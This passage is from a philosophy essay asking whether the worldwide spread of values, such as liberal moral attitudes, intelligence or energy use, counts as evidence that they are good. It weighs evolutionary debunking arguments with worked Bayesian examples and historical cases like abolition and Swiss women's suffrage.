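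Street's argument is about biological evolution, but the same reasoning applies to customs. Values that help a group grow or win wars will spread even if they are mistaken, as Verdon's claim about surviving values implies.

Huemer has a good reply to the simple version of this argument. Selection should produce loyalty to one's own group and a willingness to fight others, and liberal values oppose both. Debunking those older attitudes therefore makes liberalism look more trustworthy. Street could answer that people who reasoned their way from "my family matters" to "everyone matters" still started from a belief produced by selection.

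The comparison with mathematics also helps Huemer less than it seems to. If someone sees three lions enter a cave and two come out, the belief that one is still inside is useful only if it is true, but nobody has shown that the same holds for our ancestors' moral beliefs.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, defends realists by considering what follows if pleasure is usually good and what follows if it is not. If pleasure is usually good, then creatures that evolved to value what pleases them evolved to value something good, without having to detect any moral truth. This may show that a realist's beliefs can be right. But the argument assumes that pleasure is usually good in order to show that evolution led creatures to value something good, so it cannot then use evolution as evidence that pleasure is good.

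### How much a trend should change a belief

Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows what is at stake. Suppose someone begins with even odds that a certain value is correct, and then learns that it has spread around the world. She thinks the chance of this was 0.8 if the value is correct. If it is not, only selection and similar forces could have spread it, and she puts that chance at 0.7. The probability that the value is correct is now

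(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.40 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 0.53

She has learned almost nothing. If selection alone had only a 0.2 chance of spreading the value, the result is very different:

(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8

The trend is the same in both cases, but its strength as evidence depends on how likely it was to happen anyway. Even a trend that has lasted for centuries and reached every country may therefore be weak evidence.

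The result also depends on the starting probability. Someone who first gave the value only a 0.1 chance would raise that estimate to about 0.31 using the more favorable figures. Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, likewise holds that the choice between Huemer's explanation and its rivals depends partly on what a person already believes about morality.

Huemer could answer that many weak pieces of evidence add up. He lists nine issues on which attitudes have become more liberal, from war to colonization. Suppose each change had a probability of 0.8 if the liberal outlook is correct and 0.7 if it is not. If the changes were independent, the odds would be multiplied by 8/7 nine times, and confidence in the liberal outlook would rise from 0.5 to about 0.77. But if all nine changes had the same cause, together they would provide little more evidence than one.

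### Common causes

There is good evidence of common causes. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, points out that the campaigns against slavery and racism overlapped, and that the American Revolution set a precedent for the French. Countries negotiated the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 together at the United Nations, after a war that had horrified most of them, rather than arriving at it separately. Many societies also became richer, healthier and better educated at about the same time. *Testing Moral Progress*, an Overcoming Bias blog post, argues that rising wealth fits the history of values much better than a slow discovery of moral truth.

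Cofnas attributes the liberal trend to two causes, self-interest and empathy. Most people dislike being bullied and resist it when they can. He cites anthropologists who think that early hunter-gatherers overthrew their dominant males and lived roughly as equals until farming made armies and kings possible. If so, part of the liberal trend is a return to an older arrangement. People also have more room for sympathy in safer and richer societies. Cofnas argues that neither cause tracks moral truth, because people resent oppression whether or not it is objectively wrong, and natural selection can explain empathy.

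These explanations also account for reversals more easily. If liberalism spreads because it is true, the rise of Nazism needs a separate explanation, and Hopster thinks that calling the Nazis unusually biased explains little. Democracy has also lost ground since 2010, when Huemer's figures end. The V-Dem Institute counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024. These reversals make it harder to describe the trend as steady progress toward the truth, although a few bad decades do not refute a trend over centuries.

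### What makes a trend good evidence

*Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* argues that people can come to agree through causes unrelated to good reasoning, so a realist has to show that they agreed for the right reasons. W. D. Ross made a related point against sociologists who compared a moral code to a living body. Lillehammer quotes him as saying that a belief, unlike a body, can rest on knowledge or be a product of "wishes, hopes and fears".

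A value is less likely to have spread regardless of its merit if people adopted it after considering arguments, rather than under threat or to fit in. The same is true if they gave something up to adopt it, or if people with different histories and beliefs reached it separately.

Sacrifice, independent agreement and argument are each insufficient evidence alone. Celibacy was a sacrifice for the Shaker community, but sacrificing for a belief does not make it true. Confucius and the Jewish sage Hillel both taught a version of the golden rule, centuries and thousands of miles apart, but people everywhere have a selfish reason to want their neighbors to follow it. Argument can also mislead. Someone who loves dogs but eats pork may notice the inconsistency, and could resolve it by caring about pigs or by ceasing to care about dogs.

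Treating a trend as evidence about value doesn't require Huemer's realism. Some opponents of realism believe that what is good for us to do depends on which values would survive our own reflection. If they are right, a value's spread through reflection is fairly direct evidence about what is good. A person who accepts Street's attack on reflection will object that even careful argument only rearranges distorted values, but that attack is aimed at realists, and Street does not conclude that nothing is valuable.

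### Liberal values, intelligence and energy

The liberal trend passes these tests in some places and fails them in others. Swiss men voted two to one against giving women the vote in national elections in 1959, and almost two to one in favor in 1971. They had heard twelve more years of argument, and they were voting to halve their own share of power. But by then nearly every other country in Europe had made the change, so the Swiss did not reach it independently. Occupying armies brought democracy to West Germany and Japan, which is hardly evidence of its merits, though the fact that voters kept it for decades afterward may be.

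Abolition is a harder case. Hopster cites historical research on its timing. People had long disputed the morality of slavery, but the campaigns against it succeeded only once wage labor was a workable alternative. This weakens the case for moral discovery but doesn't refute it, since an alternative makes it easier to act on a conviction but doesn't create the conviction. British taxpayers also paid slave owners £20 million in the 1830s, about 40 percent of the government's annual spending. Former slaves had an obvious interest in abolition, so support from people who had nothing to gain is better evidence.

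Concern for animals more clearly goes against self-interest, because animals cannot organize or vote, and anyone who gives up meat for their sake loses something she enjoys, though empathy may still explain it. For the liberal trend as a whole, a reader might reasonably put the chance that it would have happened anyway at 0.5, which would raise even odds to a probability of about 0.62.

Growing intelligence differs from the change in Swiss voters' views because the voters changed their minds about what was right. Larger brains spread among the ancestors of apes and crows because they helped those animals reproduce, without any opinion or argument about whether larger brains were good. Intelligence passes the test of separate origins, since octopuses, crows and apes evolved it independently, but so does venom, which has evolved about a hundred times. Repeated evolution shows that a trait is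 useful to the animals that have it, not that the world is better for containing more of it. The same applies when companies build more capable AI because customers pay for it or because a rival might build it first.

Rising energy use is evidence about what is good for people, because they choose to buy refrigerators and electric light. Their self-interest does not weaken this evidence, since the question is what is good for them, and they are in a position to know. But they want cold food and lit rooms rather than energy itself. When LED bulbs gave the same light for a fraction of the electricity, people bought them. Energy use per person in Britain has fallen by roughly a third since 2000, and people have not had to give up lighting their homes.
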